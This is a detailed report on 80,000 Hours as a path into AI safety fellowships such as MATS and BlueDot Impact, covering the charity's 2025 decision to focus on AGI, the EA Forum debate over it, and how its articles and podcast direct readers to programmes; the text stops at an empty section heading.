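# 80,000 Hours as a route into AI safety fellowships

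## What 80,000 Hours is, and what the fellowships are

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Ben Todd and William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011, and since early 2025 it has put most of its effort into careers that might make advanced AI less dangerous. As part of that work, it steers people towards AI safety fellowships, which are time-limited, usually paid programmes in which newcomers do research or policy work under a mentor.

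### The charity

The name is the number of hours in 40 years of work, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. According to 80,000 Hours, Todd and MacAskill were about to graduate and could find no career advice that tried to compare jobs by how much good they did. They presented their early ideas in a lecture in February 2011. Several people in the audience changed their career plans, and several asked the pair to start an organisation. It ran part-time at first and hired a full-time team in 2012. EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *80,000 Hours* gives July 2011 as the founding date, while *Timeline of effective altruism* gives October. The dates may differ because the project began part-time and had no obvious first day.

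Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to use time and money "to do as much good as possible" (MacAskill, 2020). 80,000 Hours is slightly older than the movement's name. An earlier group, Giving What We Can, dates from 2009 and asks people to pledge 10% of their income to charity. In August 2011 the leaders of the two groups decided to set up a shared umbrella charity, and in November they and a few others voted on what to call the movement. In its early years 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate. From about 2015 it moved towards recommending direct work in research, advocacy and policy. This change made research fellowships a natural next step for its readers, since they are of little use to someone who plans to earn and donate.

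80,000 Hours announced in December 2023 that it would leave its umbrella organisation, by then called Effective Ventures, and did so on 1 April 2025. It now consists of a UK nonprofit company, which runs the services, and a UK registered charity, which handles donations and owns the intellectual property (80,000 Hours, 2025). It remained part of the effective altruism (EA) movement after this legal separation. The chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism, another former Effective Ventures project, sat on both new boards. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) still counts itself part of the EA "ecosystem" but describes its audience as much wider than the EA community. It aims broadly at English-speaking students and professionals aged 18 to 45 with unusual ability and an interest in helping others impartially.

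80,000 Hours is fairly small but has grown quickly. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported 36.8 full-time-equivalent staff and contractors in 2024 and costs of about $10.4 million, up from 14.7 people and $3.15 million in 2020. Its *Half-year update* put the staff at 50 by early 2026, though the two head counts are not quite comparable because the earlier one includes contractors. Twelve of the 50 worked in career services, which covers one-on-one advising, the job board and headhunting, and 17 worked on the podcast, videos and website.

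Most of 80,000 Hours' money seems to come from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that, as GiveWell notes, was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Coefficient Giving's own main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports about £45 million received by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving. The list groups donors into brackets, and the top one starts at £20 million. No other donor on it has given more than £2 million, so Coefficient Giving's true share is probably well over half.

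### MATS, BlueDot Impact and some others

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) began in late 2021. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In its early years the program was called SERI MATS and was a joint project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). By mid-2026 it had 527 alumni and more than 100 mentors, and was moving to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026).

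A fellow typically spends about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project, which the fellow and a mentor scope together in the first weeks. Mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from independent research groups. A separate research manager checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. As MATS (2026) described the programme in January, fellows have had two milestones, a research plan and then a poster at a symposium. They can then apply for another six to 12 months of funded work, and about three-quarters continue. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. The seven tracks now include policy, security and biosecurity as well as technical research.

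MATS tells applicants that it ultimately selects about 4–7% of them. They first write a general application and take a short reasoning test. Those who pass face further assessments or questions from particular mentors, who may then add their own interviews and work tests. MATS also reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Not all of that can be credited to the programme, because it selects people who already want such a career.

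BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, which people often take before they apply to a fellowship. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. It announced that it was created by the team mainly responsible for earlier rounds of a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The courses are free and online, and more than 10,000 people have taken them, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us* page. Most people start with a general course on AGI strategy and then specialise. The technical course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Each unit has two or three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call in which around eight participants discuss the material with an expert.

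As well as teaching, BlueDot directs people to other programmes, much as 80,000 Hours does. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* lists MATS and seven other programmes that its alumni have gone on to, and BlueDot offers to help participants choose between them. Its staff also look for promising people during the course and introduce some of them to fellowship organisers. One applicant may well have had help from both BlueDot and 80,000 Hours.

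Other programmes differ considerably in their requirements and pay. The AI company Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, which took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications for its autumn 2025 cohort. SPAR offers part-time, unpaid research online and accepts roughly one applicant in five. The Horizon Fellowship is for policy work. 80,000 Hours names Horizon and MATS among the "placements" it is most pleased with. It uses "placement" to mean a known case of someone getting a position through one of its services.

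### From reader to fellow

In outline, the usual sequence is to read, watch or listen to something about the risks of AI, take an introductory course, do a fellowship and then get a job in the field.

The middle of the sequence is longer for technical researchers. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (Mikhail, 2026) puts BlueDot first, followed by ARENA, a month-long bootcamp in machine-learning engineering. Next come part-time unpaid programmes such as SPAR, possibly several in a row, and then full-time paid fellowships such as MATS. Mikhail estimates that the median person who gets into a full-time paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. He admits that this estimate rests on anecdote, but if it is roughly right, getting from reading an article to starting at MATS usually takes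 years of research training, which a website can't supply. He advises people who already have such training from another field to skip most of the steps.

It is not well established how many people follow this order. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* sketches nearly the same route, including an early attempt at the competitive fellowships "just to check", but says there has been little research on what a typical path looks like. The sequence is best read as advice that people in the field give newcomers.

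The advice has some basis in what the fellowships look for. SERI MATS (2023) described its ideal applicant as someone with an understanding of the field equivalent to completing the AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment course, from which BlueDot grew. The applicant would also have research experience, generally at postgraduate level, and a strong wish to work on alignment. The January 2026 description has the same structure but names BlueDot's current courses in technical AI safety and AI governance. The selective programme at the end of the sequence therefore defines the knowledge it wants by reference to the open course near the beginning, so people who ask how to get into MATS also learn about BlueDot.

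This standard of knowledge is not an entry requirement. MATS encourages people who fall short of it to apply anyway, and has accepted some of them. For one later cohort, MATS expected anyone admitted without having taken the course to finish it before training began.

People can also discover a fellowship before they discover 80,000 Hours. MATS's advice to applicants recommends 80,000 Hours' career guide, podcast, job board and advising calls, so someone could hear of MATS from a colleague, look up how to get in, and only then find 80,000 Hours. If that person later appears in both organisations' records, it will not be clear from the records alone which contact came first.

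### What counts as a referral

From here on, "referral" means any contact with 80,000 Hours that leads a person to a programme. It can take four forms.

- Telling: the person learns that a programme exists, or that applications are open. A listing on the job board does this, and so does 80,000 Hours' collection of courses, fellowships and internships.
- Persuading: the person comes to believe that the risks of AI are serious and that working on them would be a good use of a career. Articles, podcast interviews and videos are the obvious means.
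- Preparing: the person becomes a stronger applicant, for instance because an adviser recommends a course or helps to sort out which kind of research would suit them.
- Introducing: 80,000 Hours puts the person in touch with somebody. An adviser may connect them with a researcher in the field. The headhunting team works from the other end and, as De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, explains, searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates for people to suggest to hiring managers.

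One person may go through all four forms, or only one. Some are easier to trace afterwards than others. An introduction usually leaves an email, and a website can log a click on a job listing. Persuasion is harder to trace because it may happen over several years of listening to a podcast, and the listener may not know when it happened.

A harder case is a reader who finishes an article on 80,000 Hours' website, decides to leave software engineering for AI safety, and applies to MATS some months later after a friend mentions it. By the definition above, 80,000 Hours referred this person to MATS, because its article gave them the reason to apply, even though they heard of the programme from a friend. But if the application form asks only how the applicant heard of MATS, a truthful answer would be "from a friend" and would not mention 80,000 Hours.

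The wider definition of a referral is better than one that counts only the cases in which 80,000 Hours told the applicant about the fellowship. The narrower count is easier to measure, but it would leave out much of the organisation's work, since its strategy lists explaining why and how to work on AI as one of its two main activities. The drawback of the wider definition is that referrals are harder to identify. Suppose that the same reader had found the article unconvincing, and that the friend had done the persuading as well. The reader would still have had contact with 80,000 Hours, but it would not count as a referral because it led nowhere. The page view, the friend and the application would be the same in both cases, so only the applicant could tell them apart, and only from memory.

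Calling the first case a referral also doesn't settle how to divide the credit between the article and the friend (attribution), or how what happened differs from what would have happened without the article (the counterfactual effect). The friend might have made the same argument a month later, in which case the article only brought the application forward by a month.

Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* treats recommendations from friends as a separate channel, and one comment on the post shows how the channels mix in practice. The commenter, a mid-career employee of a grantmaking organisation outside EA, saw on LinkedIn that Coefficient Giving was hiring and wrote to a college classmate who worked there. The classmate encouraged them to apply and sent links to 80,000 Hours and two other career services. Coefficient Giving rejected the application. The commenter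 then worked through the links, came away with a better sense of how urgent the problem was and where they might help, and eventually completed a BlueDot course.

80,000 Hours shares credit for this referral with the two other career services, and probably contributed by persuading and preparing the commenter. But the commenter calls the job advertisement the trigger, and thinks it very unlikely that they would have gone any further without the classmate's links and messages. Coefficient Giving, the classmate and all three career services could each fairly claim to have helped this person into the course, so adding up referral totals from different organisations would count some people several times.

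## The 2025 decision to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also produced new advice on other causes, such as pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. That largely stopped on 20 March 2025, when its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced on the EA Forum that the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping the arrival of AGI go well (*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). A long argument followed on the Forum, which hosts much of the effective altruism movement's public debate, and several 80,000 Hours staff took part.

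### What changed and what didn't

80,000 Hours gave up most new work on causes other than AI. Readers could expect no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and little or no research into careers in other areas. 80,000 Hours would also put less effort into building the EA community in general. It kept its old articles and podcast episodes online, though it warned that it might feature the articles on other causes less. Its job board still listed jobs in other areas, with a higher bar for including them, and it went ahead with a commercially published edition of its career guide, which covers many causes.

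Staff choose new work by asking how much it would help AI go better, so the work need not be about AI itself. Advice on preventing pandemics can qualify, for example, because AI may make pandemics easier to cause. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also said that some people who want to do as much good as possible should still work on something other than AI. It named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as other organisations in the field.

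The decision changed the podcast more than the advising, because advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, while the podcast had covered a wide range of topics. Someone working toward an AI safety fellowship in 2025 would probably have noticed little difference in an advising call, but a larger one in 80,000 Hours' articles and podcast.

80,000 Hours kept this focus in its current strategy, published in May 2026. The problems it focuses on include AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, and biological risks that AI makes worse. It considers these the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin", but calls itself "cause-neutral" and says its priorities would change if that view changed.

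80,000 Hours uses "cause-neutral" to mean that it has no prior loyalty to any cause and will back whichever one it thinks matters most. The term is easy to misread, because a careers adviser who is neutral in the everyday sense sets out the options and lets people choose. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that even before the decision, 80,000 Hours had never covered opera or beach clean-ups.

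### The argument for a narrow focus

80,000 Hours' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI could arrive soon, and it carries serious risks that few people are working to reduce.
2. There is still time to influence what happens, because laws and norms around AI have not settled.
3. 80,000 Hours can get more people into this work.
4. So it will do the most good by concentrating on AI, even though it has no prior loyalty to AI as a cause.

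People on the Forum disputed every step.

### How soon AGI might arrive

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 "plausible". Part of its evidence was a forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. A commenter objected that the Metaculus question was not really about AGI. A system could satisfy it by passing a few tests, such as coding and general knowledge benchmarks and assembling a complicated model car. None of the tests lasts for days or weeks, or shows whether the system can learn new tasks as fast as a person can.

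Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said that 80,000 Hours had cited it mainly to show how much forecasts had changed. His colleague Cody Fenwick said that the Metaculus forecast had moved from about 2056–58 in March 2022 to 2030. A shift of more than 25 years in only three years is a sign that AI had surprised the forecasters, but it gives little reason to trust the new date.

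80,000 Hours has since revised its AGI timeline. Through January 2026, the website version of its announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, referred to "AGI by 2030". It now refers to AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it still finds AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks it more likely to come between 2030 and 2035. It doesn't give either period a majority of the probability. Hypothetically, someone who put 25% on the years up to 2030, 35% on the next five, and 40% on later or never would fit this description.

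In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours gives a different date again, saying that AI able to do the most economically valuable mental work will "likely" exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. It chose a cautious date so the document would stay current for longer, and asks readers not to treat 2040 as an up-to-date forecast.

80,000 Hours gives no detailed reason for the January revision, but opinion in the field had moved the same way. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on 29 January 2026, Rob Wiblin describes how short forecasts spread in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then lengthened in the second half of the year. By August, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) was describing another swing that had already been well under way when the earlier episode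 came out. 80,000 Hours seems to have pushed its date back just as the evidence began to point the other way.

Ben Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

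| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

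AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd has a stake in the result, since he co-founded the charity and one of the pieces he marks is his own March 2025 article on the chance of AGI by 2030, published on the 80,000 Hours website. But he had already put the numbers he is marking in writing, and he reports that in his two clear misses among the formal forecasts, he expected much slower progress than occurred. The more important limitation is that he measures the speed of progress, not how close AGI is. Like most forecasters, he had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The complaint about the Metaculus question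 therefore still has some merit, since a system can do extremely well on benchmarks before it can take over most people's jobs.

The case 80,000 Hours makes for concentrating on AI needs only a modest claim about timing, that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade or so. That claim looks stronger now than when 80,000 Hours made it. Whether AGI would be dangerous is a separate question. The commenter zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, noted in 2025 that forecast timelines had shortened but the case for existential risk had not obviously become stronger.

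### Whether there is time to influence it

80,000 Hours thinks that people who start work now can shape rules and institutions that will be much harder to change later. Its May 2026 strategy adds that only a few thousand people work on these risks. It has also begun to suggest that time is short. The notes to its podcast episode with Todd, *We’re updating our career advice for the strangest time in history* (2026), cite some leading researchers who see a 60% chance that AI will begin automating AI research by the end of 2028.

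Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on the announcement, thought the phrase "helping the transition to AGI go well" assumed too much. He saw no credible way to make AGI safe in the time available and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to shut down AGI development. He also accused the organization of doing harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies, which in his view had used them to look responsible while racing ahead.

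A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that working out how to pause AI would fall within the new focus, but that the world was unlikely to stop developing something so commercially attractive. Bowerman told another commenter that extra time would be very useful, but he doubted that anyone could bring about an effective pause.

This dispute matters more for what newcomers should do than for whether 80,000 Hours should concentrate on AI. If Miller is right, 80,000 Hours should send people to campaigns and treaty work, and a research fellowship with a mentor from an AI company could be a mistake. He would still want the organization to treat AI as urgent.

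Another commenter raised a more serious objection, doubting that anyone knew enough to help. They predicted that experts would disagree about what to do, that the details would turn out wrong, and that people would choose whatever was convenient and justify it afterwards. Fenwick answered that telling capable people about the main problems was still better on average than not telling them, though some of the work might backfire. That expectation is reasonable, but neither side offered evidence about how earlier efforts had turned out.

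### Whether 80,000 Hours can supply the people

In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours says it has a record of moving people into careers it considers highly valuable. The Forum debate was mostly about whether a narrower organisation would be better at this.

Nick Laing, one of the critics, thought the focus on AI might be worse even if the only aim was to get people into AI work. He would have kept AI as the clear first priority while helping readers understand several causes and make up their own minds. Arden Koehler, who leads 80,000 Hours' web programme, conceded that the audience might shrink. Koehler hoped to make up for this by reaching new people, including older people whom the previous message had not attracted. Koehler also argued that some careers do so much more good than others that a smaller audience could still achieve more.

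The hope of reaching older people fits well with the first step of the argument, that AGI may arrive within ten years. On that timeline, recruiting undergraduates is a slow way to help if they need several years of research training before a fellowship such as MATS will accept them. A researcher who already has that training could apply this year. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its strategy that older people can often contribute sooner, but its website still mostly targets the younger end of its 18-to-45 range.

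### Whether a cause-neutral adviser should specialise

Even if AGI is close, people can influence it, and 80,000 Hours can supply some of those people, it might not follow that an organisation with its reputation should concentrate on AI.

The commenter zdgroff argued that 80,000 Hours should spread its efforts across causes because nobody can be very sure which one matters most. They said that putting existential risk first depends on longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things people can do. It may also depend on "fanatical" reasoning, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. Koehler disagreed, arguing that the risks from AGI were high enough to come first without fanatical reasoning, though one might have to care somewhat about people who do not exist yet.

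Another commenter argued that EA should have an organisation that gives career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should do this because it is the best candidate. Someone else used the same form of argument to reply that EA urgently needs a good career adviser for AI, and that 80,000 Hours should do that instead because it is the best candidate for that too. The choice between them therefore depends on which gap another organisation could fill sooner.

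Probably Good already gave general advice, and BlueDot Impact was already directing people towards AI safety programmes. But as the commenter Rockwell pointed out, 80,000 Hours would be hard to replace, because it had 13 years of refinement, a strong position in search results and the trust of its community. Rockwell wanted the AI work to go ahead under a new name while a smaller version of the old organisation continued. On one archived copy of the thread, Rockwell's comment has a score of 185, against 228 for the announcement, so many readers evidently had some sympathy with it.

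Staff had considered a separate website, but Koehler leaned towards changing the existing one. A new site would take time to find an audience, and the existing site would still not tell readers how urgent 80,000 Hours thought AI was. This reasoning is good if AGI is close, but if it's 20 years away, there would have been ample time to build a second site.

### People who arrive through other causes

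Much of the worry on the Forum was about people who had not yet decided what to work on. Håkon Harnes observed that people typically come to EA through causes that are easier to grasp, such as global health or animal welfare, and become interested in AI safety later. If 80,000 Hours looked like an AI organisation, these people might never get involved in EA.

Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, offered himself as an example. He found EA while looking for ways to do good with his career, and was fairly sure he would have ignored a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and in the year before the announcement the largest share of his donations went to AI. This is one case, and he is guessing about what he would have done. But readers like him matter a lot for referrals to fellowships, because someone who arrives interested in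 malaria probably won't find MATS alone, while people who already want to work on AI safety may well do so.

The decision could also reduce referrals from university groups. An organiser of the EA group at the University of Chicago said the group asked everyone who finished its introductory programme to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours. The organisers had already become uneasy about this because of the emphasis on AI, and now expected to stop. Staff suggested that they offer students a choice of advisers, or keep recommending 80,000 Hours with a warning about its priorities.

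Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours from the Centre for Effective Altruism, called the loss of newcomers to EA "definitely a hit" but thought it worth taking. Koehler was less sure that there would be a loss, since AI no longer seemed so abstract to most people. Elsewhere on the Forum, though, Koehler's personal guess was that 80,000 Hours would bring at least slightly fewer people into EA than it otherwise would have. Bowerman told Laing that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to recruit for EA. Laing replied that it recruited a great many people anyway.

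The Centre for Effective Altruism might bring in some of the people 80,000 Hours loses. A senior staff member there wrote in the thread that the Centre would continue to promote EA's general principles without favouring one cause, and would try to fill some of the gaps left by 80,000 Hours.

### Its reputation as a neutral adviser

Harnes also asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative stage. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer, but said that slow progress would probably be good for the world and that it would still have been right to tell people honestly what 80,000 Hours believed and how uncertain it was. On the evidence Todd collected, AI has not levelled off so far, so this risk looks smaller than it did in March 2025.

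80,000 Hours could lose its reputation for neutrality even if it is right about AI. One commenter thought that sending an undecided student there now felt like "a bit of a bait and switch", since all the advice would lead to AI. Another thought the announcement was an improvement, because 80,000 Hours had put AI first for years and students were better off knowing that than being given an appearance of openness. The second commenter has the better argument about honesty, but it doesn't help an organiser who needs somewhere to send a student with no settled views.

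*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a Forum post, made a related complaint, interpreting the new focus as a declaration that the search for the best cause was over. Koehler replied that the search had shifted to problems within AI. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks studying which of these was most pressing, comparing AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Koehler also wanted readers to keep asking such questions, and worried about people taking any job with "AI safety" in the title without checking whether it would help.

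### Consultation and changing course

One newcomer to EA complained that 80,000 Hours had not consulted publicly or given any warning. They argued that earlier notice would have given organisations such as Probably Good time to prepare. Another commenter, an AI safety researcher, found it odd that a small group of staff had made a decision likely to change the whole movement.

80,000 Hours did talk to people outside its staff. Conor, who works on the job board, had discussed the change with many people, and Messinger said that 80,000 Hours had been talking about it for more than a year. But these conversations fell well short of asking the community for its opinion before deciding. As an independent charity, 80,000 Hours had no obligation to ask. The complaint about notice is stronger, because 80,000 Hours could easily have given a few months' warning, which might have helped others take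 over the work it was dropping.

Staff did apologise for the tone of the post, which Laing had found upbeat and oblivious to the people it would disappoint. Bowerman said he wished he had done more to ease the disappointment, and Koehler, who had reviewed the draft, regretted not showing more of the thinking about the downsides.

80,000 Hours has never said exactly what would make it abandon its focus on AI. In the announcement, it set a "reasonably high threshold" for doing so and said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A commenter asked for something firmer, such as a public promise to return to a broad approach if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours made no such promise, saying only that it would change course if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem.

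In January, 80,000 Hours moved its expected date for AGI back by several years but kept its strategy. This is consistent with its argument, which would apply nearly as well to AGI in 2034 as in 2029, but it means that a modest delay will not be enough to return the organisation to its earlier approach.

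## Articles, podcast and videos that point readers to programmes

80,000 Hours publishes through its website, its podcast and, since 2025, a YouTube channel called AI in Context. On the website, it uses problem profiles to argue that problems such as power-seeking AI are worth devoting a career to, and career reviews to describe particular lines of work and how to get into them. It also publishes resource lists, made up mostly of links, to help readers prepare.

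### Where the website names MATS and BlueDot

Someone who wants to do technical research will probably start with 80,000 Hours' long career review, *AI safety technical research*. Several other reviews cover AI governance, including *AI policy in the US government* and *AI policy and strategy research*. 80,000 Hours also worked with its career advisers to list the resources they recommend most often, in *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) and *Want to upskill in AI policy?*.

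| Page | Introductory courses | Fellowships | Advice on readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical career review | ARENA fourth and AGI Safety Fundamentals fifth, of six places to start | MATS once, in a sentence about its mentors | Tests for jobs and PhDs, none for fellowships |
| Technical resource list | ARENA's curriculum first and BlueDot second, of five | Anthropic's first and MATS second, of ten | None for particular programmes |
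| US government review | BlueDot's governance course, first among the "top recommendations" | Fellowships in general, as one of the best ways in | Some take college graduates, many require an advanced degree |
| Policy resource list | BlueDot's governance course first | The policy streams of MATS and Astra sixth | Mostly length and place |

The technical review is surprisingly little use to someone looking for MATS. It mentions the programme in one sentence, in a bullet point about courses for people who want more practice at machine-learning engineering. A newcomer would learn that MATS mentors mostly do empirical research, but not what the stipend is, how long the programme lasts or how to apply. BlueDot appears only under the name of the older course it grew from, although 80,000 Hours lists that course's curriculum first in its further reading.

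The review's age probably explains much of this. It still relies on a 2022 estimate that about 300 people worked on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, and on what one research group said about hiring in 2023. 80,000 Hours has kept other parts current. The podcast episodes listed at the end include a 2026 interview with Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety at Google DeepMind.

The review is much more specific about readiness for a job. 80,000 Hours reports that, as a rule of thumb, Google DeepMind's safety team would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk straight away to anyone who could add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. For a top-20 PhD programme, 80,000 Hours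 suggests something like a first-author workshop paper plus a third-author paper at a major conference.

It's hard to turn these into advice about fellowships. Someone who passes the Anthropic test could apply for a job and might not need MATS, and failing it doesn't show whether MATS would take them. Employers can also learn less about a person from coding tests, such as fixing a bug, now that AI is "very good at multi-hour software engineering tasks", as Todd said on the podcast in May 2026.

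The 2025 technical list is a better place to find MATS, but 80,000 Hours introduces all ten fellowships with a single sentence, promising "structured support with mentorship, funding, and access to active researchers", and then gives only their names. That is misleading for SPAR, whose participants work unpaid. The list isn't ordered by difficulty either. Anthropic's fellowship comes first, and SPAR, which is much easier to get into, comes fifth. A beginner who works down from the top will apply to two of the hardest programmes before reaching one that might accept them. Mikhail's step-by-step roadmap would help that person more.

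80,000 Hours does better in the policy list, where it notes where most fellowships take place, how long they last or whether they are full-time. A reader with a job and a family in Leeds can quickly rule out the year in Washington. It also says that the LawAI fellowship is for lawyers and law students. In the US government review, 80,000 Hours warns that most federal jobs require US citizenship, which would spare some people a wasted application. In the same review, it describes BlueDot's governance course as a selective course that takes six days full-time and has alumni at research organisations such as RAND and GovAI.

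*Overview of introductory resources in AI Governance*, an EA Forum post from outside 80,000 Hours, recommends the 80,000 Hours guide to people still deciding whether to work in the field. It recommends BlueDot's course to those who already have a relevant background or have read something like the guide. Adding a sentence beside each course about who it is for would improve 80,000 Hours' own lists.

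### From a problem profile to an application

Suppose that a software engineer with five years in industry and no research experience comes across the website. She might get from there to MATS like this:

1. She reads the problem profile on power-seeking AI, which 80,000 Hours revised heavily in 2025, and decides that the risk is real.
2. She looks for something to do about it. The site menu has AI career reviews next to the problem profiles, and 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* has more than 20 guides to choose from. She picks technical research because she can program.
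3. In a box near the top of the technical review, she reads that a strong software engineer could apply for some research jobs right now, even without a background in machine learning.
4. She tries to reproduce a paper, as Google DeepMind suggested, and gets stuck. She goes back to the review's section on learning the basics, and ends up taking BlueDot's technical course.
5. She finds MATS on the 2025 resource list, follows the link and fills in MATS's general application.

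The advice at the third step could easily lead her to apply for jobs and never look at a fellowship, which could be the right decision for a very good engineer. By the fifth step she may also have heard of MATS from BlueDot, so she could honestly name BlueDot on her application instead of 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours also directs readers to its own services. It recommends a call with an adviser at the top and bottom of both resource lists, and it ends the technical review with the same offer, followed by current openings from its job board. The policy research review also sends readers to the job board when they are ready to apply. A reader who follows the most prominent link on these pages will usually take at least one more step within 80,000 Hours before reaching a fellowship.

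A broken link can also stop a reader who is already convinced. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) makes the general case for taking AI seriously and links to a hub of AI career resources. The link was broken when the article first appeared on the EA Forum. A reader pointed this out and got a corrected link in reply, but anyone who had clicked it earlier had to find the resources themselves.

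80,000 Hours also gives advice on applying. In *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, a staff member with hiring experience describes the frustration of reading 50 bland applications in a row while feeling certain that some came from people worth interviewing. The post introduces two guides, one on becoming a better applicant within a week and one on how the organisations 80,000 Hours recommends tend to hire. Both are about jobs, but the advice to make one's skills obvious to a busy reader should carry over to fellowships.

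### What podcast listeners hear

For years, the podcast has included advice on getting into the field. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* has a March 2018 interview with Jan Leike on how to become a machine-learning alignment researcher. Another early episode, number 47, is about whether a PhD or a programming job, the obvious choices before MATS existed, is the faster way in.

80,000 Hours now advertises its podcast as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". Most of its recent episodes are about AI research, risk and news. These may well persuade listeners that AI safety is worth working on, but those who want to know what to do next need one of the career episodes.

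The clearest recent example is Todd's interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, one of the hosts, which 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026. In the chapter "How to break into AI safety in three months", Todd describes what he calls a standard playbook.

Todd advises listeners to start with a crash course in the main problems, the forecasts and the organisations involved. For this he recommends a list of 11 readings on the 80,000 Hours website and then a BlueDot course, which he says is often what people recommend most. Next, the listener picks a broad type of work, such as operations, communications, policy or technical research, and talks to as many people in it as possible. Todd suggests asking them what to do over the next three months to be in the best position for a particular job. Then the listener applies for as many jobs and fellowships as they can, and uses any spare time to make something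 to show employers.

Todd names BlueDot but no specific fellowship. He says only that there are more and more fellowships, that they last from three months to two years, and that it is worth applying to all of them. Listeners have to go to the written summary for next steps. There, Qureshi recommends the job board for finding fellowships, a three-month guide by the 80,000 Hours adviser Matt Beard, and a one-on-one advising call.

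Three months is believable for some kinds of work but looks optimistic for technical research. Earlier in the interview, Todd says people without a background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy within a couple of months. For technical research, 80,000 Hours warns in its career review that building the necessary skills might take several years, though it has seen exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields do it in less than a year. Todd's evidence is that he and his colleagues have seen many people change career this quickly. But they would naturally hear more from those who succeeded, and he doesn't say how many people tried the same steps and failed.

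He says that many of the jobs are very competitive. Anyone who gets no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill at a startup, in government or in another cause, or stay where they are and help by donating, explaining AI risk to others or building political support. He also doesn't think everyone should hurry. Because younger people can gain so much influence over ten years, he generally advises them to plan for AGI arriving somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, while established people can concentrate on the next few years. A first-year student who listened to the whole episode could reasonably decide to put off applying.

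"Apply to all of them" is sensible advice for an individual, because applying takes little effort. But if thousands of listeners follow it, 80,000 Hours will produce far more fellowship applicants than fellows, and its influence will look larger if measured by applications than by places.

80,000 Hours also recommends other people's podcasts. Both resource lists include The Cognitive Revolution, an independent show about AI. Its episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* features Ryan Kidd, one of the two executive directors of MATS, which the host introduces as the largest AI safety research mentorship programme and, by many accounts, the most effective. Someone could start listening to the show on 80,000 Hours' recommendation, hear that interview a year later and apply to MATS without remembering how they found the show.

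### AI in Context

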